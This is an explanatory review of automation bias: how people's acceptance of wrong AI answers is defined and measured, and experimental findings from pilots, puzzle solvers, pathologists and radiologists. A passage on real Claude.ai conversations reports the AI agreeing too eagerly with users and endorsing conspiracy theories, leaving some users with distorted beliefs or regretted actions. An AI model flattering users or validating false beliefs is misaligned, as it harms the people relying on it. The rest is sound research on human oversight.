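# Automation bias and meaningful human override of AI-generated answers

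## What is automation bias, and how is it measured?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of checking it oneself, even when other evidence contradicts the output. Psychologists began studying it in the 1990s among pilots who flew with computerised warnings and checklists. It now concerns far more people, including patients who ask chatbots about their medicines and professionals who work from AI-generated summaries and diagnoses, usually on the understanding that a human will catch the mistakes. Experiments can test how often people catch them and what helps, but the results depend a good deal on what the experimenters choose to count.

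A woman asks an AI assistant how long she has to return a pair of boots. It confidently tells her sixty days, but the limit on her receipt is thirty. If she relies on the reply and tries to return the boots on day forty-five, she makes a commission error, which means acting on a wrong output. She might also paste in the shop's terms and get a summary that leaves out a clause ruling out returns of worn shoes. If she misses the clause for that reason, she makes an omission error, which means missing a problem because the system did not point it out. The reply and the summary are both knowledge outputs, a term that covers any answer, summary, diagnosis, analysis or recommendation that an AI system produces and a person may act on.

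Overreliance is accepting wrong outputs, and underreliance is rejecting correct ones. The woman with the boots would be underrelying if the assistant correctly gave thirty days and she ignored it because a chatbot had once misled her. A reviewer is the person who can accept, change or reject an output before anyone uses it, and an override is a decision to change or reject it. The woman is her own reviewer, while in a hospital the reviewer may be a radiologist. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) write that people should follow an AI's recommendations if and only if they are correct, and override them otherwise, but that people in experiments often cannot do this.

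*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) counts accepting a wrong output as automation bias only if contrary evidence was available. A pilot who follows a bad navigation instruction shows the bias if the instruments contradict it, but has only made a mistake if nothing does. The paper also excludes operators whose workload gave them no reasonable chance to check. It distinguishes a weak form of the bias, in which people never consult the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the system anyway. A reminder to check the instruments would not help a pilot with the strong form, who has already read them and still believes the system.

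### From the cockpit to the written answer

In an early experiment in 1992, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues put pilots in a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of the pilots complied, compared with 25% who made the same error with a traditional checklist. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes another simulation, in which a false fire message appeared on the engine display. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of an engine fire were available, but virtually all the pilots shut the engine down based on the message alone. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that such a message would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

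By 1998, Mosier, the psychologist Linda Skitka and their colleagues had defined automation bias as the omission and commission errors that come from using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people who had such cues with people who had none. Skitka details the design in *Automation*, a final report to NASA.

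Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They had to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target using a joystick, while also pressing the correct button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. There were 100 of these events. Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid, a panel that announced events and recommended the response. The experimenters told them that the aid could miss events or give faulty directives, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events and displayed a wrong directive for six others.

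Students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events, compared with about 3% for students without it. When the aid displayed a wrong directive, students who had it complied about 65% of the time, or 3.92 times out of six on average, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one of these students made no commission errors, and nearly a quarter followed all six wrong directives.

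The 41% is firmer evidence than the 65% that the aid itself changed behaviour, because only the 41% can be compared with a control group. Students without the aid had no advice from it to follow. The abstract of the 1999 article says that the unaided group outperformed the aided group on the monitoring task, and it clearly did on the unannounced events. Overall, though, in Skitka's report the aided students got 88.67 of the 100 events right and the unaided students 83.68. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, the aided group averaged 83.03 correct responses and the unaided group 71.85. By subtraction, the aided students got fewer than six of the other twelve right, and the unaided students got nearly all of them. The aided students therefore got about eleven more events right when the aid worked and about six fewer when it failed. A fair measure of automation bias has to identify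 that loss while still taking the gain into account.

The students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 81% for its announcements of events and 82% for its directives, when both were 94% reliable. This is hard to reconcile with Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 account, which linked automation bias with complacency and, according to Jovchevski and colleagues, traced both to overtrust in the automated system. Skitka and her colleagues had put more weight on saving mental effort as a cause. A 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera is important for the definition because it found automation bias in people who had only one task, such as reading an electrocardiogram. Researchers had until then mostly linked the bias to divided attention, as in a cockpit, but someone reading a chatbot's answer may have nothing else to attend to.

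The definition of automation bias changes very little when an AI gives written answers, but measuring it changes a great deal. In Skitka's simulator, every event had one correct response, and the gauge needed to identify it was on the same screen. An AI-written briefing may contain thirty claims, two of them false. A reader may keep the conclusion, correct a date and overlook an invented reason, so "accept" and "reject" are too crude to describe her response. The conclusion can even be right when the reasoning given for it is wrong.

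Fluent writing makes automation bias worse, a problem that doesn't arise with a gauge reading. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier findings that readers of long written explanations are prone to believe plausible ones without closely checking their accuracy or logic. Readers also often have no correct answer to check against. They may never have opened the document that would contradict a summary, and for some questions no such document exists.

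When facts settle whether an answer is correct, experimenters can place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among otherwise sound outputs and count how many the reviewers catch. For long texts, it makes sense to count claim by claim, because a reviewer who fixes one error out of three has neither accepted nor rejected the whole text.

### Why agreement proves little

The easiest thing to record is how often people agree with the AI. The usual formula is the agreement fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the number of decisions that match the system's divided by the total number of decisions. A high agreement fraction is not, on its own, evidence of automation bias.

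Two reviewers can agree with an AI equally often even if one catches every error and the other catches none. Suppose that 90 of 100 outputs are right. A reviewer who accepts those 90 and rejects the other ten agrees with the AI 90% of the time. A reviewer who accepts all ten wrong outputs and rejects ten right ones also agrees 90% of the time.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that a person's final decision may match the AI's because the AI persuaded them or because they would have made the same decision anyway. The switch fraction addresses this problem by measuring how often people change their decision to agree with the AI when they initially disagreed with it. But it doesn't distinguish between switching to a right answer and switching to a wrong one.

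Both measures remain common. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found each measure in eight of them. They conclude that neither shows whether people relied on the AI when they should have. Many of the experiments also used questionnaires about trust, but these are no substitute because people's answers may not match their behavior. For example, the pilots who shut down an engine because of a single message gave the right answer on their questionnaires.

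### Accepted errors and overturned judgments

A better measure is the share of outputs known to be wrong that people accepted, reported separately from the share of right outputs they rejected. Separate reporting matters because an overall score can improve even when people don't catch more wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment on whether written explanations help people use AI advice. The explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so they accepted about six in ten wrong recommendations either way. The paper warns against reading the overall gain as evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

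The share of wrong AI outputs that people accept includes cases in which they would have made the same mistake alone. To isolate the AI's effect, researchers need to know what each person thought before seeing its output. They can then count how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgment, which medical researchers call a negative consultation.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured automation bias in 28 trained pathology experts. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on screen. The AI improved performance overall. In about 7% of cases, though, an expert whose first estimate was accurate gave a worse one when the AI's advice was inaccurate. The team cites a review that found rates between 6% and 11% in other medical fields. The AI may not have caused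 all of these reversals, since an expert can give a different estimate two weeks later without seeing any advice.

A measured rate of automation bias can be low because it includes cases in which the bias could not have occurred. If people first judge correctly and then receive wrong advice in one case out of eight, and they switch to the wrong answer in half of those cases, the rate is about 6% of all cases but 50% of the cases in which a switch could have happened. Both rates are correct, but only the second measures how likely people are to abandon a correct judgment when the AI gives them wrong advice.

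Estimates such as a tumour-cell percentage allow a finer measure, the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Weight of advice is the change in a person's estimate divided by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. A pathologist who starts at 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of advice of 0.5. Zero means the advice changed nothing, and one means complete adoption. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people in general move about 30% of the way towards advice, while family doctors in one study of cancer risk moved 54% of the way towards an AI's. The measure is undefined when the first estimate and the advice are the same, because the gap is then zero. It also doesn't measure whether the change was an improvement.

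Schemmer and colleagues built the pair of measures that many later experiments adopted. A participant makes a decision, sees the AI's advice, and decides again. Each of the three steps can be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. They set aside the four in which the first decision and the advice already agree. The other four are these:

| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Name |
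|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance (underreliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance (overreliance) |

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of useful corrections that people take up. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right first decisions that survive wrong advice. In the notation that *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) takes over for an experiment on diagnosing colds, influenza and dengue:

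$$RAIR = \frac{\sum CAIR_i}{\sum CA_i} \qquad\qquad RSR = \frac{\sum CSR_i}{\sum IA_i}$$

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) defines four terms for each case. CA is 1 if the person's first decision was wrong and the advice was right, and CAIR is 1 if, in such a case, the final decision was right. IA is 1 if the first decision was right and the advice was wrong, and CSR is 1 if, in such a case, the final decision was still right. Each term is otherwise 0.

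Suppose a participant is initially wrong on 25 questions where the AI is right, and switches to the AI's answer on 15 of them. Their RAIR is 15/25, or 0.60. On ten other questions, the participant is initially right and the AI is wrong, and the participant keeps their answer on seven. Their RSR is 7/10, or 0.70. Wrong advice overturned the other 0.30 of these right first judgments, so RSR is one minus the earlier measure, with the denominator fixed. A participant who always defers to the AI gets an RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, while one who always ignores it gets the reverse.

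These two numbers are much more informative than an agreement rate, but they require everyone to answer before seeing the AI's answer. Researchers class answering first as a "cognitive forcing" method, intended to make people think for themselves, so the experiment may reduce the behaviour it measures. Raees and Papangelis found this two-step design in 20 of their 22 studies. Outside the laboratory, people mostly read the AI's answer first, and they often ask because they have no view of their own. RAIR and RSR also exclude cases in which the person and the AI make the same mistake, though these may be common among people who ask a chatbot about a subject that is new to them. For those people, the simple share of wrong outputs accepted is still the more useful figure.

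### Telling errors apart and being willing to reject them

A reviewer who catches few errors may be unable to see them, or may see grounds for doubt and let the outputs through anyway. The rates so far do not separate these two explanations, but signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with decisions on uncertain evidence, does. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out the theory's standard form, in which an observer reports a signal whenever the evidence passes some threshold. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply the theory to job tests in which candidates have to check work done with an AI.

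For a reviewer of AI outputs, the signal is that an output is wrong, and reporting it means rejecting the output. Each output looks more or less suspicious. Wrong ones look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer rejects whatever lies above a personal threshold. Let H be the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects and F the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects. Then:

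$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The first quantity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two groups as the reviewer perceives them, in units of their spread. When d′ is 0, the reviewer does no better than chance, rejecting right and wrong outputs at the same rate. The second, c, is where the threshold sits relative to the midpoint between the groups. A reviewer with a positive c rejects an output only when quite suspicious of it.

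Here are two reviewers who each see the same 200 outputs, 20 of them wrong.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected, of 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Right outputs rejected, of 180 | 18 | 2 |
| H | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| F | 0.10 | 0.011 |
| d′ | about 1.5 | about 1.4 |
| c | about 0.5 | about 1.6 |
| Correct decisions overall | 87% | 91% |

For A, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28. Their difference, d′, is 1.53, and minus half their sum, c, is 0.51. For B, the two z-values are −0.84 and −2.29, so d′ is 1.45 and c is 1.56.

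A and B discriminate between right and wrong outputs almost equally well. B caught four errors to A's twelve mainly because B is far less willing to reject an output. If B kept the same d′ but adopted A's threshold, the formulas predict that B would reject about 12 of the wrong outputs and 19 or 20 of the right ones, which is very nearly A's record. B therefore needs a reason, or permission, to act on existing doubts rather than lessons in how to spot errors.

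The bottom row of the table shows how accuracy can mislead. B makes more correct decisions than A but lets through twice as many wrong outputs, sixteen against eight. A reviewer who never rejected anything would score 90% and also beat A. When errors are rare, reviewers can score high overall accuracy by accepting nearly everything. (Which reviewer an organisation should prefer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which a later section covers.) *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly argues that studies of AI interfaces cannot show whether a design has shifted the user's threshold if they report only accuracy and agreement with the AI. If a warning or training course makes people reject more outputs, and H and F rise together, people may have become stricter without getting better at telling right from wrong.

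These figures are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. B's F is based on only two rejections. With one, d′ would be 1.7, and with three it would be 1.3, so the small gap between A and B is weak evidence of a real difference. If a reviewer rejects none of the right outputs, z(F) is infinite, and researchers have to adjust the counts slightly before using the formulas. The formulas also assume that suspicion varies as much among right outputs as among wrong ones. And d′ depends on how hard the errors are to spot, so it compares reviewers fairly only when they have seen the same material.

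Some of the literature reverses these labels. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) defines a "hit" as accepting correct advice and a "false alarm" as accepting incorrect advice, and counts only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. On any given set of cases, reversing the labels leaves d′ unchanged and flips the sign of c. A positive c then means reluctance to accept the AI's advice, whereas in the table above it means reluctance to reject it.

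### Questions with no right answer

The agreement fraction, the switch fraction and the weight of advice can be calculated without knowing which outputs are wrong, but they don't distinguish good reliance from bad. Telling them apart requires knowing which outputs are wrong, and for many of the things people ask an AI, nobody knows. There may be no correct answer to which of two good candidates to interview, or whether to move an elderly parent into care. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes this point about personal and moral advice, and cites earlier work in which AI advice influenced people's moral judgments even though the advice was inconsistent.

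Inconsistent advice suggests a method. The experimenter prepares two versions of the AI's output, alike in length and tone, one recommending option A and the other option B, and assigns them to participants at random. Influence is then a subtraction:

$$\text{influence} = P(\text{chooses A} \mid \text{AI recommends A}) - P(\text{chooses A} \mid \text{AI recommends B})$$

If 70% of people choose candidate A when the AI recommends A, and 45% choose A when it recommends B, the recommendation moved choices by 25 percentage points. This measure doesn't require knowing which candidate was better, because both groups saw the same two.

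A third group that sees no AI output shows what people would choose on their own. If 60% of that group choose A, the recommendation for A raised its share by ten percentage points and the recommendation for B lowered it by fifteen. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) included such a group. Its researchers gave 3,793 British and American adults four scenarios, each built around a known bias such as the pull of sunk costs, and randomised whether people saw no AI advice, had to click for it, saw it by default, or saw a version that encouraged them to reflect. They found that AI advice can reduce such biases, depending on the AI's design and the bias involved. This design tests whether AI advice changes decisions, but researchers would also have to vary the recommendation to learn whether people would follow the AI just as readily in the other direction.

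A person torn between two candidates may sensibly let a good argument tip the balance, so being swayed by a recommendation is not a fault in itself. To measure automation bias more directly, the experimenter can add a fact to the file that counts against whichever candidate the AI recommends, and show it to only half the participants. People who check the file should follow the recommendation less often when it contains this fact. If participants shown the fact follow the recommendation as often as the others, either they did not read the file or they read it and deferred to the AI anyway.

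## How often do people accept wrong answers from AI?

In experiments, people with no special expertise have accepted from about a fifth to four fifths of the wrong AI outputs they looked at. Much of that variation comes from how hard the errors were to spot. The experiments also differ in what they count, and the highest figures include mistakes that people would have made without any AI.

### Puzzles with an unreliable assistant

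Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the most famous one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, though ten seems the obvious answer. Participants could open a chat window and ask GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, about each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on about half of the puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, with a short explanation each time.

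Across the three experiments, people who had opened the chat and received a wrong answer gave that answer as their own 73.2% of the time. They overrode it about 27% of the time, finding the right answer in 19.7% of all cases and still getting the puzzle wrong in 7.1%.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", but the 73.2% overstates how much the AI changed, because people without AI also fall for the tempting answers. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Another 238 people had the assistant, and they solved 71.0% of the puzzles for which it had the right answer and 31.5% of those for which it had the wrong one. A wrong assistant therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. That average includes the puzzles on which they never opened the chat, which were nearly half. If the whole drop came from the puzzles on which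 they did open it, the drop there was about 27 points. This is much smaller than the 79.8% of wrong answers they accepted, so they would probably have got many of those puzzles wrong anyway.

Right answers from the assistant raised scores by 25 points, while wrong ones lowered them by 14. People whose assistant was wrong half the time averaged about 51%, slightly better than those who worked alone. On these figures, the assistant raises scores if it is right on more than about 36% of the puzzles, assuming that people consult and follow it equally often however accurate it is.

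Access to the assistant also made people more confident. Average confidence in the first experiment was 77.0% with the assistant and 65.3% without it, and it did not fall significantly when people happened to get more puzzles on which the assistant was wrong. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after every puzzle and were about equally confident whether the assistant was right or wrong. Still, each extra ten points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of a correct answer. People who trusted AI more followed its wrong answers more often, and in the first experiment people who did well on a short intelligence test followed them less often.

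### Giving up "I don't know"

The sensible response to many questions is to admit that one doesn't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still do so when an AI is at hand. They ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, who answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that a language model was likely to make up, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time.

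In one experiment, 843 people answered either with or without the option of asking the AI. These are the results when no money was at stake:

| | Without AI | With AI available |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" or no real answer | 32% | 2% |
| Right answer | 28% | 11% |
| Wrong answer (the remainder) | about 40% | about 87% |

The extra wrong answers replaced nearly all the "I don't know" responses and more than half of the right answers. The loss of right answers is the clearer sign of overreliance, because some of these people would have known or guessed the right answer without the AI. In another experiment, with 853 participants, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it. "I don't know" responses fell from 35% to 1%, and right answers fell from 27% to 7%. In a third experiment, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and the average rose from 29.6 without AI to 75.9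 with it.

Someone who has never seen the film has no evidence against the AI's answer, so accepting it would be a mistake but not automation bias under the stricter definition of Jovchevski and colleagues. Accepting the answer would even be reasonable if the AI were usually right, but Marcoccia and colleagues did not test that case. When they tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the models often answered correctly, although all three failed on the hardest question. People's readiness to say "I don't know" also depended on the procedure. In the experiment with confidence ratings, only 17% of responses without AI were "I don't know", perhaps because the ratings encouraged guessing.

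### Errors that are easy or hard to see

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table, a figure that an AI had supposedly taken from it, and the rules for deciding whether the figure was correct, so the evidence against a wrong figure was in view, much as it was in Skitka's flight simulator. The researchers had written the AI's suggestions themselves. Each worker checked ten figures, and the researchers scored the last seven, of which four were wrong.

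The workers accepted between 18% and 69% of errors, depending on the kind. They caught 82% of errors in which the number itself was garbled, for example when two digits were confused, and about 77% of those in which the number was in the table but belonged to another year or category. They caught only 31% of errors in which the figure broke one of the rules and a worker had to understand that rule to see the problem. In one table, the suggestion was correct, but seeing this required knowing two ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of workers judged it correctly.

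Everyone in this experiment worked with AI suggestions, so the results cannot show how many of the accepted errors the AI caused. A worker who misunderstood a rule might have picked the same wrong figure from the table without the AI.

Some of the workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer wrong suggestions than the others did, which Beck and colleagues treat as a sign that the extra work discouraged checking. But these workers also rejected fewer right suggestions, and their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others. In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have raised their threshold for rejecting a suggestion without making them worse at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

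Attitude towards AI and automation was the strongest predictor of performance. About 1,200 of the workers had completed a survey on the subject a week earlier. Sceptics caught more errors than those with favourable views and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. Part of their advantage may come from the fact that four out of seven suggestions were wrong, since a person who rejects more suggestions will then tend to score higher even without being any better at spotting errors.

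### Rewards, feedback and deadlines

Small payments had mixed effects in these experiments. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a bonus of 75 pence for finishing in the top 10%, and it made no meaningful difference. Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants ten cents for each right answer and took away ten cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for "I don't know". In the experiment with 843 people, this raised the share of right answers among those with AI from 11% to 16%, and of "I don't know" from 2% to 8%. Participants asked the AI for help an average of 4.53 times out of six, down from 5.27 without the payments.

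At those rates, a typical participant with the AI would still lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about three cents for one without it and nothing for someone who answered "I don't know" every time.

Shaw and Nave found a much bigger change in their third experiment, with 450 people online. Some of them earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether their answer was right.

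| When people had opened the chat | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a wrong answer | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Rejected a right answer | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| d′, from these rates | about 0.3 | about 1.2 |

People rejected more wrong answers and fewer right ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. The d′ values are rough because they pool everyone's answers and leave out puzzles on which people did not open the chat. The experiment also can't separate the effects of the money and the feedback. People learned from the feedback that the assistant was often wrong, which users of a real chatbot may not find out for weeks, if ever. Even with both the money and the feedback, people followed 57.7% of the wrong answers.

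The second experiment tested time pressure on 485 people, 228 of whom had 30 seconds for each puzzle. Those with the time limit followed wrong AI answers about as often as people with unlimited time did (72.3% and 74.6%), but they were less able to find a better answer. Without the AI, their accuracy was 32.6%, compared with 46.9% for people with unlimited time. In the pooled analysis, the deadline cut the share of wrong AI answers that people replaced with the right one by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2%.

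### Sound advice and slanted summaries

Relying on an AI might also do harm when its answers are right, if people lose the ability to do without it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) studied 67 people over four weeks to see whether this happened. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They discussed the items with a chatbot running GPT-4o and judged them again, then judged new items alone.

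The study does not measure how often people accept wrong answers, because the researchers tested the chatbot on 55 items beforehand and removed the six it got wrong. It does show that people often accept correction, since participants who started out wrong changed their judgment in 81% of conversations, a RAIR of about 0.81. Those who started out right kept their judgment 99% of the time, but the chatbot was agreeing with them, so this does not show whether they would have resisted bad advice.

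Participants' accuracy on new items without the chatbot was 15.3 points lower at the end of the last session than at the end of the first. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes this as a decline from before the study started, but participants had already used the chatbot before the first of these tests. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before talking to the chatbot, is a better guide to lasting skill. It fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The study also had no group that did the same task for a month without AI, so tiredness or boredom could explain some of the decline. The evidence that the chatbot eroded people's skills is therefore weak, although it clearly did not improve them.

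An AI summary can also mislead without stating anything false, by changing the emphasis of the original. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. The university calls this "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%.

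The researchers had picked summaries that drastically changed the tone of the reviews, for example from negative to positive. In their wider tests, AI summaries changed the sentiment of reviews in 26.5% of cases. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), gave 21.86% for its summarisation tests. If every altered summary moved buyers by the full 32 points in the same direction and the others had no effect, the average shift over all summaries would be eight or nine points. The models were also fairly old or small, such as GPT-3.5-turbo. Readers of the summaries had no original reviews to compare them with, so their choices show the influence of a slanted summary, not a failure to check it.

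### Signs of harm in real conversations

Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely see whether a person acted on an answer. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week of December 2025. Claude.ai is the consumer service of the AI company Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. The team used Claude models to classify the conversations so that nobody had to read private messages.

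About one in 2,100 conversations (0.048%) showed signs that a user had taken on a distorted view of reality, for example by acting on a conspiracy theory that the AI had endorsed. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values. Some had sent messages written by the AI and later regretted it. The researchers think these figures are probably a lower bound, because people who act on bad advice may never return to the chat to mention it.

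Conversations with at least a moderate potential for such harm were far more common, making up about 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those on software development. The potential for harm usually came from the AI agreeing too eagerly with what the user already believed, and less often from it inventing facts. The experiments above therefore miss much of this problem, since in most of them the wrong answer comes from the AI rather than the user. Users may also miss it. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received more approval than average.

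### Why the rates cannot be averaged

The studies report percentages of different things:

| Study | Wrong outputs | Main figure | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave | About half | 73.2% of wrong answers followed, once people had opened the chat | No AI |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Nearly all | 2% of responses were "I don't know", against 32% without AI | No AI |
| Beck and colleagues | Four of seven | 18% to 69% of wrong suggestions accepted, by type of error | No group without AI |
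| Rani and colleagues | Known errors removed | 81% of wrong first judgments corrected | The same people before the chat |
| UC San Diego | Summaries picked for extreme changes of tone | 84% would buy, against 52% | Original reviews |
| Sharma and colleagues | Unknown | 0.048% of all conversations show a distorted belief taken on | No comparison group |

The 73.2% and 0.048% figures are compatible because the first is a share of the wrong answers people received, while the second is a share of all conversations, most of which may have contained no serious error.

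Experiments also plant errors far more often than errors occur in most everyday use. If people accept 73% of wrong answers and half of all answers are wrong, they accept about 366 wrong answers in every thousand. If only 2% are wrong, they accept about 15. The 73% rate could also change, because people who rarely meet an error have less reason to look for one, but there is little evidence on this. People who learned the result of each puzzle became much better at rejecting wrong answers. But when Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions wrong without telling anyone, people treated the later ones no differently.

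The choice of task matters just as much. Shaw and Nave's assistant gave the answers that people find tempting, and Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that a model would probably get wrong. A chatbot's real mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than these.

The stakes were also low. People who gave a wrong answer lost at most a small sum or a chance at a modest prize, whereas someone with a medical bill or a tax return has a reason to look elsewhere. They are also free to do so, while Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help. But people at home have no experimenter asking them to judge each answer, and may pay less attention. The laboratory rates could therefore be too high or too low for daily life. The comparison with people who had no AI is stronger evidence. Two teams randomly assigned people to work with or without it, and in both cases wrong answers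 from the AI made people less accurate than they would have been alone.

### Would a person's advice do the same?

None of these studies gave one group a wrong answer from an AI and another group the same answer from a person. The experiments with a no-AI group compare bad advice with no advice, so a friend who confidently said that the ball cost ten cents might have misled just as many people. The shopping experiment compared AI writing with human writing, but the texts were different.

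Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants deferred unusually strongly, given that people typically move only about a third of the way towards another person's advice. But that figure comes from other experiments, in which people had their own view to adjust, whereas many of those answering the film questions probably had none.

Earlier research comparing people's responses to algorithms and to other people has had mixed results. Shaw and Nave cite work in which people often preferred an algorithm's judgment to a person's on structured tasks, and other work in which people used an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake. Beck and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Glickman and Sharot, who found that interacting with an AI can amplify people's biases more than interacting with other people does. That is evidence of an effect specific to machines, but it concerns biases that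 build up through interaction, not the acceptance of a single wrong answer. To test whether people respond differently to a wrong answer because it comes from a machine, an experimenter could show everyone the same wrong answer with the same explanation and tell half of them that a person wrote it.

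## Do expertise and training protect people?

Professionals know more about their subject than the volunteers who answered puzzles and film questions, so they should be better able to reject an AI's wrong answers. Experience does seem to help when a question has a right answer, though professionals still accept many errors. It has not visibly helped with judgment calls, where two options are defensible and an AI argues for one. It is unclear whether training in the use of AI helps, because the main trial of trained doctors had no untrained group for comparison.

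### Mammograms and chest X-rays

Two studies from 2023 are the usual starting point. Both concern an older kind of system, which classifies medical images and doesn't write answers.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that supposedly came from an AI. In the main set of 40 mammograms, the researchers made 12 of these suggestions wrong. The radiologists gave the correct rating this often:

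| Radiologist's experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, though they still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. They did no worse when the suggestion was right, so they were better at telling good suggestions from bad, not just more suspicious of all of them. In signal detection terms, their d′ was at least about 0.8, while the inexperienced group's may have been close to zero. These are rough minimums, since a radiologist can reject a wrong suggestion and still choose the wrong rating. The moderately experienced group did only slightly better than the inexperienced group, which suggests that this protection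 takes a long time to develop.

Nobody in the experiment rated the mammograms without suggestions, so the table can't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did. Some of the gap between the two columns must come from the right suggestions helping.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure, along with chest X-rays, and asked whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Ordinary AI predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Predictions from a deliberately biased AI, which for example gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points, about four times the size of that gain.

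Some clinicians also saw highlighting on the parts of the X-ray that led to the AI's prediction. With the biased AI, the highlighting often fell on areas unrelated to the diagnosis, which should have warned clinicians that something was wrong. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. That was about two points better than with the biased AI alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

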